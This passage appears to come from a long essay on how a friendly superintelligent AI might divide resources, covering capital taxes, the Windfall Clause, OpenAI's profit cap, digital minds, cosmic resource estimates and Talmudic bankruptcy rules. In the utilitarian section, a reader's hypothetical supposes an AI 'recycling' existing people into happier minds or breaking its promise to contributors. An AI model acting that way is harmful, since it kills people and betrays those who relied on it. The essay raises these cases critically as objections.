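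But the rich tend to save more, and they can invest in private companies that are closed to small investors. Suppose two people each have $1 million and capital earns 100% a year. One reinvests 90% of her income and the other reinvests half of his. After ten years she has about $613 million and he has $58 million, though neither has done any work. Trammell and Patel write that income in such a world is "almost completely divorced from any notion of 'merit'."

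They see a high, progressive and worldwide tax on capital as essentially the only way to stop this. In one respect it would be easier than taxing people now, because the state would no longer have to let people keep their earnings to get them to work. But capital can move abroad. Suppose an investor has equal holdings in two countries and puts all her new investment in the one with lower taxes. If capital earns 5% a year, her holdings there take most of a decade to become twice as large as those in the other country. If it earns 100%, they take a year. If a friendly AI controlled most resources everywhere, owners would have nowhere else to put their money, so the AI would only have to decide whether taxing them was right.

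Others doubt that lasting rule by the rich is likely. In a later post, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander calls it "a tiny shoreline" between two much likelier outcomes, annihilation and plenty. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* argues that shares in Anthropic or OpenAI wouldn't protect their owners, and that billionaires are no safer than the rest of us. This seems right if the AI doesn't care about people, because shares would protect their owners only if the AI were willing to honour them.

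A friendly AI could also change what owners are allowed to do with their property. The epilogue to the AI 2040 scenario describes permanent property rights in space, with some people buying up other people's galaxies. *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* replies that the rich end up in control only because people can sell their claims, and that the system's designers could choose not to allow this. Nozick would object to banning a sale that both sides want. But the seller's children have no say in the sale, and they might have preferred to inherit the galaxy rather than the proceeds.

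### Caps, pledges and public funds

Companies and governments can let owners keep some of the gains and share the rest. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, under which an AI company would promise in advance to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. They suggested counting profits above about 1% of the world's output as a windfall. In 2017, when world output was $81 trillion, that threshold would have been $810 billion a year, far more than any company had ever earned.

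Such a promise costs little at first because the company will probably never reach the threshold. If it promised half of everything above $810 billion and then earned $1.8 trillion, it would owe about $500 billion, or roughly $60 for each person on Earth. No leading AI company has publicly adopted the clause.

OpenAI set a different limit in March 2019, when it created a for-profit arm and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the non-profit parent. Alexander thought this was "about as socially responsible as you can get" for a company trying to build AI.

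In December 2024 OpenAI announced plans to restructure, which it completed on 28 October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on returns. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the board and received a stake of about 26%, then worth some $130 billion. It also received a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

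Whether the non-profit does better or worse depends on how much the company turns out to be worth. To simplify, suppose investors had put in $10 billion with returns capped at 100 times that amount, nobody else had a claim, and the warrant paid nothing.

| Total value of the company | Non-profit's part under the cap | Non-profit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
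| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

The stake is better for the non-profit if OpenAI becomes just a very successful company, but the cap would have been much better if OpenAI built a superintelligence that transformed the economy, which is the case that matters here.

Some AI founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, signed the Giving Pledge in 2024, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that all of its co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. People who keep such a pledge give up a lot of spending on themselves, but they usually still choose where the money goes. A founder who gave 80% of his galaxies to causes he picked would therefore keep most of his influence over the future.

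A public wealth fund would give the public a share of ownership instead. The government buys or receives stakes in companies and uses the returns for its citizens, much as Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Epstein's *Lead, Own, Share* (2025) applied the idea to transformative AI. Anthropic included national funds with stakes in AI in a list of policy ideas in October 2025, and OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026. These funds would pay people whether or not they had helped create AI, but each would pay only its own nation's people. An American fund would leave out the 95.8% of the world's population that lives elsewhere, the same exclusion Bostrom complains about.

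### Where resources do the most good

A utilitarian would ask what the resources could do before asking who has a claim to them. She would choose the rule that gave Ann all the energy, because it produced the most good years. She would count a good year the same no matter when the person living it was born.

Unlike equal shares, spending the gains where they do most good avoids what Hubinger calls the tyranny of the present, because people born later count as much as people alive now. The AI also doesn't have to work out who contributed what. Hubinger says this approach is in some sense the right thing to do and close to what he would ideally want. He puts Yudkowsky's CEV in the same category, but an AI following CEV would divide resources this way only if people would want it to after thinking longer.

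Among people who are much alike, the rule would give everyone roughly the same, since extra resources do less good for someone who already has plenty. But Nozick also used his 1974 book to attack utilitarianism, by imagining a "utility monster" who gets so much more happiness from resources than anyone else that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that people may one day be able to build such a being.

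They use the name "super-beneficiaries" for minds that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A digital mind might need far less energy than a person, and no house or food. It might run fast enough to live through many years while a person lived through one. Its designers might remove most of its suffering, or give it pleasures that no human brain can produce. They could also make as many copies of it as they had room for.

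Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the matter and energy within our reach could support something like 10^35 human lives or around 10^58 digital minds, which is about 10^23 times as many.

In the earlier example, Ann got one good year from each unit of energy. If a digital mind got 1,000 good years from each unit, a utilitarian AI with 100 units would give them all to the digital mind, producing 100,000 good years and leaving nothing for Ann or Ben. Giving Ann a single unit would reduce the total by 999 good years.

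The AI might also create many minds rather than one very happy one. If it wants the largest total well-being, it should prefer 1,000 minds with a well-being of 0.2 each to ten with 10 each, because 200 is more than 100. Parfit called the general form of this result the repugnant conclusion. The AI could avoid it by maximizing average well-being instead, but then it might have a reason not to create a happy person whose life would be slightly worse than average.

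Whether digital minds feel anything is also uncertain. Bostrom and colleagues say it is quite unclear how sophisticated an artificial agent can become before it is sentient. A superintelligence might know, but if it gave the universe to digital minds because it wrongly believed they were sentient, they would enjoy none of it.

### What people alive now could lose

One of Hubinger's readers wrote that he was not an optimal configuration of matter, and that gently turning him into something optimal would probably take more resources than "unceremoniously recycling" him. An AI that gave no priority to existing people might therefore take everyone apart and use the material to make happier minds.

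A utilitarian can reply that killing people frightens the others and breaks promises they relied on. That reply works in ordinary life, but it is weak against a superintelligence that could kill people painlessly and without warning. An AI that did so would also not be friendly in the usual sense, since it is hard to describe it as good for people. A friendly AI could perhaps secure the lives of those already here first, and follow the rule only with whatever was left.

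Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise along these lines, in which super-beneficiaries might get 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. A utilitarian who wants the largest total would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Most humans might think it at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because 0.01% of such a vast supply would still make them far richer than they are today. If neither side knows who will get its way, both would do well to settle for the compromise. People who care about influence have less reason to accept it, since they would give up nearly all control over the future.

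Hubinger noted that the greatest-good rule gives nobody a selfish reason to help. His reader thought the problem was worse, because a selfish person who expects a friendly AI to recycle her has a reason to stop anyone from building it, or at least to delay it and enjoy herself in the meantime. Hubinger also admitted that people now alive might be hard to persuade to agree to the rule, and some of them will decide what the AI is for.

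Another reader suggested making the greatest good the AI's goal and treating a promise of some resources to people who helped as part of how to achieve it. If setting aside a thousandth of the supply for helpers raised the chance of a friendly AI from 10% to 11%, the expected good would rise by almost a tenth. Once the AI existed, though, it would have the same reason as the hitchhiker to break the promise, because the helpers' share could do more good if it went to super-beneficiaries.

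## How scarce resources would be

If helpers were promised a thousandth of the supply, whether anyone else would miss it would depend on how much there is. The readers who each hoped for a baby universe assumed there would be plenty, but TwistingFingers did not. Published estimates suggest that a friendly AI would have an enormous but limited supply of energy and matter, and that some other things would stay scarce however large that supply was.

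### From a basic income to the stars

Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5% of its output would pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. For 7.6 billion people that comes to about $300 trillion, so total output would have to be about $6 quadrillion. World output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjusting for price differences between countries. The economy would therefore have to grow to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size.

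That takes about six doublings. Over the past century output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years, and at that pace six doublings would take 210 years. The economist Robin Hanson expects the economy to double every year, or even every month, once computers can run emulations of human brains. If he is right, six doublings would take six years, or even six months.

The Sun could supply far more than this. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts its output at about 4 × 10^26 watts and the power humanity controls today at about 12 trillion watts. If the Sun's output were divided equally among today's 8.2 billion people, each person would have about 4,000 times as much power as all of humanity uses now.

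To capture that power, an AI might take Mercury apart and turn it into mirrors and solar collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated in *Eternity in six hours* that this would take about 31 years if it started with one square kilometre of solar panels and each batch of collectors powered the mining for the next. About six hours of the Sun's output would then be enough to launch small self-copying probes at every galaxy they could reach.

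Probes couldn't reach every galaxy we can see. Space is expanding, and the most distant galaxies are receding so fast that even light leaving Earth today would never reach them. How many galaxies the probes could reach depends on how fast they travel.

| Top speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 million | Ord |
| 50% | 116 million | Armstrong and Sandberg |
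| 80% | 762 million | Armstrong and Sandberg |
| 99% | 4.1 billion | Armstrong and Sandberg |
| 100% | 20 billion | Ord |

Using Armstrong and Sandberg's 2013 figures, Bostrom and colleagues estimate that people could eventually reach 10^18 to 10^20 stars. Ord's more recent upper limit is higher, at 10^21 to 10^23, partly because Armstrong and Sandberg counted only bright galaxies and assumed that the expansion of space would slow their coasting probes. Ord notes that probes travelling at a tenth of light speed would reach only a thousandth as much matter, which would coincidentally lower his range to 10^18 to 10^20 too.

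Most of these stars would take a very long time to reach. Even at the speed of light, reaching half of the available galaxies would take up to 30 billion years. But setting out is not very urgent, since each year of delay puts only about three more galaxies out of reach. An AI that spent a thousand years deciding how to divide the galaxies would lose a few thousand out of 20 billion.

TwistingFingers was worried about computation rather than stars, but the amount of computation available also depends on how long the AI waits. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling. By Ord's figures, an AI that waited 500 billion years might get a trillion times as much computation from the same energy. He warns that there may be no hardware that works reliably in such cold, and other researchers have questioned whether waiting helps at all.

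All these estimates could be badly wrong, because they assume that no other civilisation has claims on the same stars and that dark energy, which drives the expansion of space, keeps a constant density. *Multidisciplinary Science in the Multimessenger Era* (2025) reports about three-sigma evidence that dark energy is changing, which physicists would treat as a strong hint. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025) describes a model that fits the recent data, in which the universe collapses when it is 33 billion years old, about 19 billion years from now. In other models the expansion slows enough that there is no limit on how many galaxies people could reach. Bostrom and colleagues also mention that we might live in a computer simulation that stops soon after superintelligence arrives, in which case the stars may never have been available.

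An error of this kind would have to be huge to affect most people's comfort. Even if the lowest estimate were a thousand times too high, an equal share would still be about 122,000 stars per person.

### One per cent for a million contributors

At the low estimate of 10^18 stars, an equal split would give each of 8.2 billion people about 122 million stars. The AI could instead set aside 1% of the stars for a million contributors and divide the rest equally among everyone, including the contributors.

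| | Equal shares | With the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who didn't help | 122 million stars | 120.7 million stars |
| A contributor | 122 million stars | 10.1 billion stars |

Each person gives up about 1.2 million stars, and each contributor gets 10 billion from the fund. In the earlier example of ten people, the reward could have left the others in hardship, but here it is hard to think of anything the farmer in Peru could do with 122 million stars that he couldn't do with 120.7 million.

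Equal shares still give the higher total satisfaction if extra stars matter less to people the more they already have. Economists often model this with logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of a person's resources adds the same amount of satisfaction, whether she goes from one star to two or from a million to two million. Each contributor ends up with 83 times an equal share, or about 6.4 doublings. Everyone else loses 1%, or about 1/69 of a doubling. Together, the contributors gain 6.4 million doublings and the others lose about 119 million, so the losses are roughly 19 times the gains.

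The ratio of losses to gains depends on how quickly extra stars lose their value. If satisfaction is the square root of what a person receives, as in the veil of ignorance example, the losses are about five times the gains. If every star counts the same no matter how many a person has, the losses and gains are equal.

A supporter of the reward could say that losses nobody notices shouldn't count. Parfit argued against ignoring imperceptible harms, using the example of a thousand torturers who each increase a victim's pain by too little for him to feel. But those increases add up to agony for one person, whereas here each person loses 1% once and nobody ends up badly off. If the AI instead took 1% from everyone a hundred times, for a hundred different groups of helpers, anyone outside all of those groups would be left with 37% of what they started with.

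The comparison also leaves out any benefit from the prospect of a reward. With logarithmic utility, this reward would make up for the loss if it increased the supply of stars by just under 1%. It could also do so by making a friendly AI more likely. If we assume, very cautiously, that being dead is no worse than having only one star to live on, raising the chance of a friendly AI from 10% to 10.006% would be enough. That is a far smaller rise than the farmer needed in the example of ten people.

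### The first few months

A friendly AI would start with the computers, factories and hospitals that people had built, so for a while there would not be enough for everyone.

Around 60 million people die each year, or 5 million a month. Suppose the AI can cure anything, but has the equipment to treat only a million people in the first month, two million in the second, four million in the third and eight million in the fourth. If it treats the people closest to death first, it can save everyone from the fourth month on, but 8 million people will have died in the first three months.

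If the AI rewards its million contributors by treating them first, nearly a million more people die than if it had treated the sickest first, because only about 600 of the contributors would have died that month without treatment. Reserving 1% of the stars for the same contributors would not seriously hurt anyone.

Equal shares would not help here either, because one 8,200th of a treatment is useless. The AI would need another rule for choosing whom to save, such as a lottery or priority for the sickest.

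Nobody knows how long the shortage would last. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years, but they assume it takes five years to turn each batch of rock into working collectors, and a superintelligence might be much quicker. In their estimate, most of the planet is dismantled in the last four years, which suggests that growth of this kind would feel slow until near the end. If the AI could put patients into suspended animation, they could wait for treatment without dying.

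Bostrom and colleagues note that people who care a lot about their own survival may care a lot about how soon superintelligence arrives. An 85-year-old contributor might therefore gladly swap her 10 billion extra stars for a place near the front of the queue. So the reward that would help her most would also lead to other people's deaths.

### Things the AI can't make more of

An equal share of the Earth's land would be about 1.8 hectares per person, counting Antarctica and the Sahara. The AI could perhaps build other planets with better beaches, but some people would still want to live in Jerusalem or in the house where their grandmother was born. Collectors would still want an original Vermeer, even though the AI could copy it atom for atom.

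Rank is scarce in a different way, because only one person can be the richest and, unless there are ties, half of all people have to be in the poorer half. If the AI multiplied everyone's stars by ten, people who cared about being ahead of their neighbours would gain nothing. A contributor who cared about rank might be happier with two stars in a world where everyone else had one than with 122 million in a world where everyone had the same.

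Equal shares would stop people from competing over wealth at first, though they could still compete at chess or over looks. The AI could satisfy a contributor's wish for rank by giving her a title instead of a larger share of the stars. That would use almost no resources, but other people might still mind being ranked below her.

### Wishes about everyone else's share

Some people have wishes that no share would satisfy. Suppose Ann wants no animal to suffer anywhere. If the AI gives her 122 million stars, she can prevent animal suffering around those, but she cares just as much about other people's stars. Suppose Ben, who wanted to fill a galaxy with people of his own religion, decides he wants as many believers as possible. He can always use another star, but unlike Ann, he gets part of what he wants from each one.

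Ann's wish might not be hard to grant if few people strongly want the opposite. Arbital argues that an animal-rights activist shouldn't need to seize control of CEV, because CEV counts how strongly people feel, and most people would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence could give them whatever else they wanted.

Wishes about everyone's future become dangerous when a few people want something terrible. In a note added to the same page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting how such people could exploit one way of bargaining. Suppose that the AI picks one person at random to decide everything if people can't agree, and that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. Suppose this hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. If the talks fail, the others have a 99% chance of a future worth 1 and a 1% chance of one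 worth −100, for an average of −0.01. That is worse than getting nothing, so they would do better to let the 1% have every star in return for a promise not to create the hell.

Distance will eventually end some of these disputes. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years, groups of galaxies will be so far apart that nothing can travel between them. Ann could no longer check on the animals in other groups, and nobody there could affect hers. If she wants a rule that protects animals everywhere, it has to be in place before then.

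### People who copy themselves

Equal shares are also hard to maintain if people can make more people. Suppose a digital person called Dana makes a copy of herself, then she and the copy each make another, and so on. After 33 doublings there are about 8.6 billion Danas, more than the 8.2 billion other people. If every mind gets an equal share, the Danas have 51% of the stars, and each other person's share falls from 122 million stars to about 60 million. At one doubling a day, this takes about a month, and ten days later the Danas have 99.9% of the stars.

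Bostrom and colleagues compare this to child support. A state can promise to support every child whose parents don't, because people have children slowly and most parents provide for their own. If one parent could have a billion children in a month, the promise would soon bankrupt the state. They see a similar problem with voting. If digital minds can vote, a society has to deny some of them equal votes, limit the creation of new voters, or accept that power goes to whoever can pay for the most copies.

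They suggest splitting a parent's vote with each new copy or child, so that her "clan" never gains votes by growing. The AI could treat stars the same way. Dana's original 122 million stars would then have to support all 8.6 billion Danas, at about one seventieth of a star each. Dana would no longer gain by copying herself, but the newest Dana would have far less than a neighbour who never made any copies. She at least remembers deciding to copy herself. A luck egalitarian would object to giving less to a child whose parents had split their share many times, because the child made no such decision. The AI could avoid this by requiring anyone who wants to create a new mind to set aside enough for it to live well, as they also suggest.

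Ordinary population growth would have the same effect more slowly. After about 27 doublings, an equal share would fall from 122 million stars to one. At one doubling every 35 years, roughly the world's growth rate in the late 1960s, that would take about 940 years. Most of the galaxies within reach are billions of light years away, so there would be as many people as stars long before anyone could get to most of the stars.

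Nobody has shown that a digital mind like Dana is possible, but many people who have studied the question think it is. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimate was a 50% chance that someone would create a computer system with subjective experience by 2050. Asked to assume that the first one appeared by 2040, they thought digital minds might together have as much capacity for well-being as a billion humans within five years of that date. Most doubted that super-beneficiaries would account for much of it within ten years. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the survey probably included too many people who already took digital minds seriously.

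### When people have enough

If people eventually have all the comfort they want, they will have little reason to fight over it. Some people therefore expect the main conflict to be about influence.

The physics suggests that keeping people comfortable would take very little of the Sun's energy. Humanity uses 12 trillion watts, or about 1,500 watts per person. The energy the Sun gives off in a hundredth of a second, if it could be stored, would supply one person at that rate for more than 80 trillion years. Ord expects stars to stop forming between one trillion and 100 trillion years from now.

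Bostrom and colleagues call a value "resource-satiable" if a limited amount of resources can satisfy it. They say that in a world of great plenty it would be especially good for such values to get at least a tiny fraction of the total. They call this idea "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. For example, a planner who cares only slightly about animals might allow factory farming in a poor country because it makes meat cheaper, but ban it once the country is rich enough that even her slight concern outweighs the higher price of meat. It might also hardly matter whether an extremely rich state gives 0.1% or 10% of its income to poor people abroad, as long as it gives something.

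The argument for epsilon-magnanimity covers only values that people oppose because of the resources they would use. The 1% fund for rewarding helpers would take very little from each person, which should satisfy those who object on these grounds. But someone who opposes the reward because she thinks it unfair won't change her mind when she learns how little it takes.

Selfish wants may never run out. Under logarithmic utility they don't, because every doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility. A person using 1,500 watts lives as people do now, but she might want a much larger mind that runs a million times faster, or consider life as a billion copies of herself better than life as one. People with billions of dollars often keep trying to make more, although they may want rank or influence rather than comfort.

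The desire for safety is harder to satisfy than the desire for comfort, because the power someone needs to feel safe depends on how much others have. Suppose Ann and Ben would each be content with one star, but each is afraid of being attacked. If Ben gets ten stars to protect himself, Ann may want ten as well. A friendly AI that protected them both would remove this reason for wanting more, if they trusted it.

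If people's selfish wants can be fully met, rewarding contributors takes nothing they want from everyone else, but it also does nothing for the contributors. A donor who already has everything she wants from 122 million stars gains nothing from another 10 billion, so the prospect gives her no selfish reason to help. The reward would still attract people like Ben, including the power-hungry ones whom Hubinger's critic worried about. Rewarding contributors with comfort was supposed to avoid attracting such people, but extra comfort would motivate hardly anyone if equal shares already provided as much as people wanted.

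## Dividing a supply too small for every claim

Suppose a friendly AI has 300 units of energy to divide among three people. A farmer claims 100 units because he is a person like anyone else. Ben claims 200 because he also has a condition that takes a lot of energy to treat, and a donor claims 300 because she helped create the AI. Even if all three claims are valid, they add up to twice the supply. Philosophers and economists have studied problems like this for decades, and rabbis for about two thousand years, though mostly in cases about debts.

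### Claims and how strong they are

John Broome's essay *Fairness* (1990) sets out an influential philosophical theory of how to treat competing claims. In Broome's sense, a person has a claim to something when the distributor owes it to her. The AI might have a good reason to give extra energy to a surgeon who would save lives with it, but that reason doesn't give her a claim to the energy, because the AI would be providing it for her patients' sake.

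Broome thought fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. He didn't want "proportion" taken too precisely, but he insisted that equal claims require equal satisfaction, stronger claims require more than weaker ones, and weaker claims still require something.

*Treating Broome Fairly*, by Piller, quotes an earlier paper in which Broome wrote that claims can come from needs, from general rights such as the right to life, or from a debt of gratitude. Ben's claim comes partly from need, the farmer's from a right that everyone has, and the donor's partly from gratitude. Someone who accepts all three sources has to say how strong each claim is, and can't just declare that only need counts or that helpers should take everything. Not every need creates a claim, though. Piller points out that if he needs an onion for his dinner, hardly anyone owes him one, except perhaps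 a neighbour he has helped before.

Fairness in Broome's sense depends only on how people are treated relative to each other, so if the farmer, Ben and the donor all get nothing, the AI has treated them perfectly fairly. Broome accepted this, but he thought there was a separate moral requirement to satisfy claims where possible. Other considerations can also outweigh fairness. Broome (1998) argues in *Kamm on fairness* that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that you should save the five because the greater good matters more here. So even if equal shares were the fairest division, the AI might have sufficient reason to choose another.

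### When the good can't be split

An AI can divide energy in almost any proportion, but some goods, such as a heart operation, are indivisible. For these, Broome recommended a lottery in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of her claim.

Piller stresses that a lottery is only partly fair, because it gives people with equal claims the same chance but leaves them with unequal results. Withholding the good from everyone would be fairer, and rivals sometimes prefer that. Two competing states, for example, might rather see a prestigious project go to neither than settle it by coin toss. The AI could likewise put an original Vermeer in a museum instead of raffling it among collectors, but nobody would want it to withhold medicine for the sake of fairness.

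In the earlier example of a treatment shortage, the AI could save one million of the five million people who would otherwise die in the first month. An equal lottery would give each of them a 20% chance. About 600 of the five million would be contributors. If the AI treated the contributors' claims as twice as strong, each would have about a 40% chance, so about 120 more contributors would live and about 120 other people would die in their place.

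The philosopher Brad Hooker finds weighted lotteries implausible. Suppose you need a medicine to save your life and he needs it to save his little finger. If a life matters a thousand times as much as a finger, the lottery would give him about one chance in a thousand of getting the medicine. Hooker thinks giving you the medicine is completely fair, so he sees no reason to take even that small risk of your death.

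Piller agrees that you should get the medicine, but he argues that Broome's theory implies this too, because a lottery between very unequal claims is less fair than satisfying the stronger one. He thinks lotteries make sense when claims are close. If two people finish a job early and only one can go home, it seems unfair to risk sending home the one who did much less. But if one did only slightly more, Piller would accept a weighted lottery.

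Others disagree even about close cases. Lazenby argues in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries* (2014) that a fair chance should count only after the AI has made the outcome as fair as possible. If contributors had stronger claims to treatment, this view would seem to favour treating all 600 of them, about 480 more contributors than an equal lottery would save. James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood object that the right weights for a lottery are almost impossible to calculate. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (2016) takes up their objection.

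Contributors may not have stronger claims to treatment. Piller notes that anyone applying Broome's theory has to decide what people have claims to. If patients have a claim to a reasonably long life, a young patient has a stronger claim than an old one, but if they only have a claim to treatment, age makes no difference. Similarly, a debt of gratitude could give a contributor a claim to thanks, or to extra stars, without giving her a stronger claim to a hospital bed. The AI could then run an equal lottery for the beds and reward her later with something else.

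### Four rules for a bankrupt estate

The farmer, Ben and the donor face what economists call a bankruptcy problem. For example, someone dies leaving debts larger than his estate, and a judge has to decide how much each creditor gets. Barry O'Neill published an early mathematical study of such problems in 1982, using an old puzzle about four sons who share an inheritance. In *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* (1985), Aumann and Maschler explained a passage that had confused scholars for centuries.

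In the passage, three creditors are owed 100, 200 and 300. It gives divisions for estates of 100, 200 and 300, but no general rule. The divisions are neither all equal nor all proportional, and one scholar suggested that someone had copied the numbers wrongly.

The table compares the Talmudic division with three other rules. Each cell gives the farmer's amount, then Ben's, then the donor's.

| Rule | Supply of 100 | Supply of 200 | Supply of 300 |
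|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional division | 16⅔, 33⅓, 50 | 33⅓, 66⅔, 100 | 50, 100, 150 |
| Constrained equal awards | 33⅓, 33⅓, 33⅓ | 66⅔, 66⅔, 66⅔ | 100, 100, 100 |
| Constrained equal losses | 0, 0, 100 | 0, 50, 150 | 0, 100, 200 |
| Talmudic rule | 33⅓, 33⅓, 33⅓ | 50, 75, 75 | 50, 100, 150 |

Proportional division gives everyone the same fraction of their claim. Constrained equal awards gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed. Constrained equal losses makes everyone fall short of their claim by the same amount, except that nobody gets less than zero. This last exception matters for the farmer, who gets nothing in any of the three cases.

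Aumann and Maschler traced the Talmudic rule to another passage, about two people holding a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half, and they get three quarters and one quarter. The second person has conceded half the garment to the first, so they split equally only the half they both claim.

Any two of the three creditors divide what they jointly receive in the same way. When the supply is 200, the farmer and Ben get 125 between them. The farmer claims only 100 of this, so he concedes 25 to Ben. Ben claims 200, so he concedes nothing. They split the remaining 100 equally, which leaves the farmer with 50 and Ben with 75. Aumann and Maschler proved that for any supply and any set of claims, exactly one division follows this rule for every pair.

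To find that division, the AI gives everyone equal amounts until the farmer has half his claim. Ben and the donor then share each new unit equally until Ben has half of his. After that, each new unit goes to the donor until she has half of hers. Once the supply passes half the total claimed, the rule divides losses the way it divided gains. With 500 units, for example, each person would get 33⅓ units less than they claimed. *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors* describes glassware, designed by the political scientist Marek Kaminski, that divides liquid in the right amounts.

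Under the Talmudic rule, the choice between equality and reward depends on the size of the supply. With 100 units, the donor gets the same as the farmer, and with 300 she gets three times as much. Proportional division gives her three times as much even when the farmer gets only 16⅔ units, which might not be enough to live on.

Aumann and Maschler suggest a psychological reason for changing the rule halfway. A creditor who gets less than half of what he lent writes off the debt and is glad of whatever he gets, while one who gets more than half thinks about how much he is missing. It also seems unjust for one creditor to recover most of his money while another loses most of his.

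Creditors are worse off after a bankruptcy than before they made the loan, so they may see the outcome as a loss even if they are paid something. The farmer never lent the AI anything, so whatever he gets is a gain. This may be a reason to prefer constrained equal awards, the rule the medieval scholar Maimonides adopted for bankruptcies. A researcher who gave up $1.5 million in salary is more like a creditor, but only for the $1.5 million.

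### What the rules take for granted

All four rules assume that everyone agrees on the size of each claim. A bankruptcy judge can look up what each creditor lent, but nobody has agreed that the donor's help is worth 300 units, and she has a reason to ask for more.

Suppose she persuades the AI to recognise a claim of 600, and the supply is 300.

| Rule | Donor's amount if she claims 300 | Donor's amount if she claims 600 |
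|---|---|---|
| Proportional division | 150 | 200 |
| Constrained equal awards | 100 | 100 |
| Constrained equal losses | 200 | 300 |
| Talmudic rule | 150 | 150 |

In this case, the claimant takes everything by exaggerating under constrained equal losses, but gains nothing by it under equal awards or the Talmudic rule. An AI that is unsure how much people contributed therefore has some reason to avoid rules that award more for every extra unit claimed.

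The rules also leave out how strong each claim is. *How to be absolutely fair Part I* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2024) distinguishes a claim's strength from its amount. Someone who lent $60 has a claim to more money than someone who lent $20, but not a stronger claim to repayment. The farmer might have a strong claim to a small amount of energy, and the donor a weak claim to a large amount. Putting both claims on one scale as "100" and "300" hides this difference. Even when the numbers are agreed, proportional division isn't the only reasonable choice. *How to be fairer* (Heilmann and Wintein, 2015) argues that a general principle of fairness doesn't imply it.

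The Talmudic rule also gives strange results when billions of people have small claims and a few people have very large ones. Suppose 10,000 helpers claim 1,000 units each and everyone else among eight billion people claims one. With four billion units, everybody gets half a unit. If the supply then rises by 0.25 per cent, all the extra goes to the helpers, who end up with 999.5 units each while everyone else still has half a unit. A small error in estimating the supply could therefore greatly change how much the helpers receive.

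### A floor first, then a reward

More simply, the AI could choose an amount to guarantee everyone and give rewards only out of what is left. Wintein and Heilmann offer a reason to put the guarantee first. In one of their examples, Romeo owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60 but has only 40 left. Abram's claim is "absolute", because he should get all of his 20 no matter what Romeo owes anyone else. In another, Anna works one day a week and Beta works three, and together they create something worth 20. Anna's claim is "notional", because the size of her part depends on how her work compares with Beta's, so she has no complaint if she gets 5 and Beta gets 15.

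Wintein and Heilmann think fairness gives priority to satisfying absolute claims as far as possible over satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If the farmer has an absolute claim to what he needs to live, and the donor has only a notional claim to a reward, the AI should pay for the farmer's needs first. But if the donor had a valid contract for a fixed sum, her claim would be absolute too, and she could object to the AI paying for his needs first.

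Let S be the supply, n the number of people, f the floor for each person, k the number of helpers, c the most that any helper can get as a reward, and t the fraction of the surplus available for rewards. If S is greater than nf, the reward fund is

R = the smaller of t(S − nf) and kc.

Otherwise, R is zero. Everyone gets (S − R)/n, and each helper gets a further R/k if they all helped equally.

Suppose there are ten people, two of whom are helpers. The floor is 6 units, a quarter of the surplus can go to rewards, and no helper's reward can exceed 5 units.

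| Supply | Reward fund | Each person who didn't help | Each helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 19 | 24 |
| 100 | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| 80 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 60 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 40 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

As the supply falls from 100 to 60, the reward disappears before anyone drops below 6 units. If it falls further, the AI can't pay the full floor, so everyone gets the same. Above 100, the helpers have reached the cap, and everyone shares any further gains equally. (A cap also makes it less tempting to gamble with everyone's lives in the hope of a huge reward.)

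A floor of 6 units gives Ann six good years but Ben only a year and a half. If Ben didn't help create the AI, and it raises his floor to 24 units so that he also gets six good years, the floors use 78 units instead of 60. With a supply of 100, each helper's reward then falls from 5 units to 2.75.

### What each side would say

An egalitarian could object that when the supply is 100 units, the farmer gets 9 instead of the 10 he would get from equal shares. If she argues from human rights, her objection is weak, because the farmer already has what he needs. But if she argues from luck or shared inheritance, a floor doesn't meet her objection, because those arguments still apply once people have enough. She could accept the formula but demand a floor of 10, which would leave nothing for rewards until the supply passed 100.

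According to the incentive argument, the farmer still gains on average if the prospect of this reward raises the chance of a friendly AI from 10% to more than about 11.1%. If it doesn't, the case for taking his unit depends on what the helpers deserve.

A contributor's main objection is that she gets no reward when the supply is 60. Broome said that weaker claims still require something, and here she receives nothing for her claim to gratitude. But to give each helper even one extra unit, the AI would have to reduce everyone else to 5.8. If people need 6 units to stay alive, saving them seems a sufficient reason to be a little unfair to her. If 6 units provide a comfortable life, her objection is much stronger.

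The AI could also postpone her reward. If there were no surplus in the first few months, the AI could record what it owed her and provide it once there was one. She would lose little by waiting if she lived to receive it. Waiting would be much worse for an 85-year-old contributor, who might die before she was treated and get nothing for her help.
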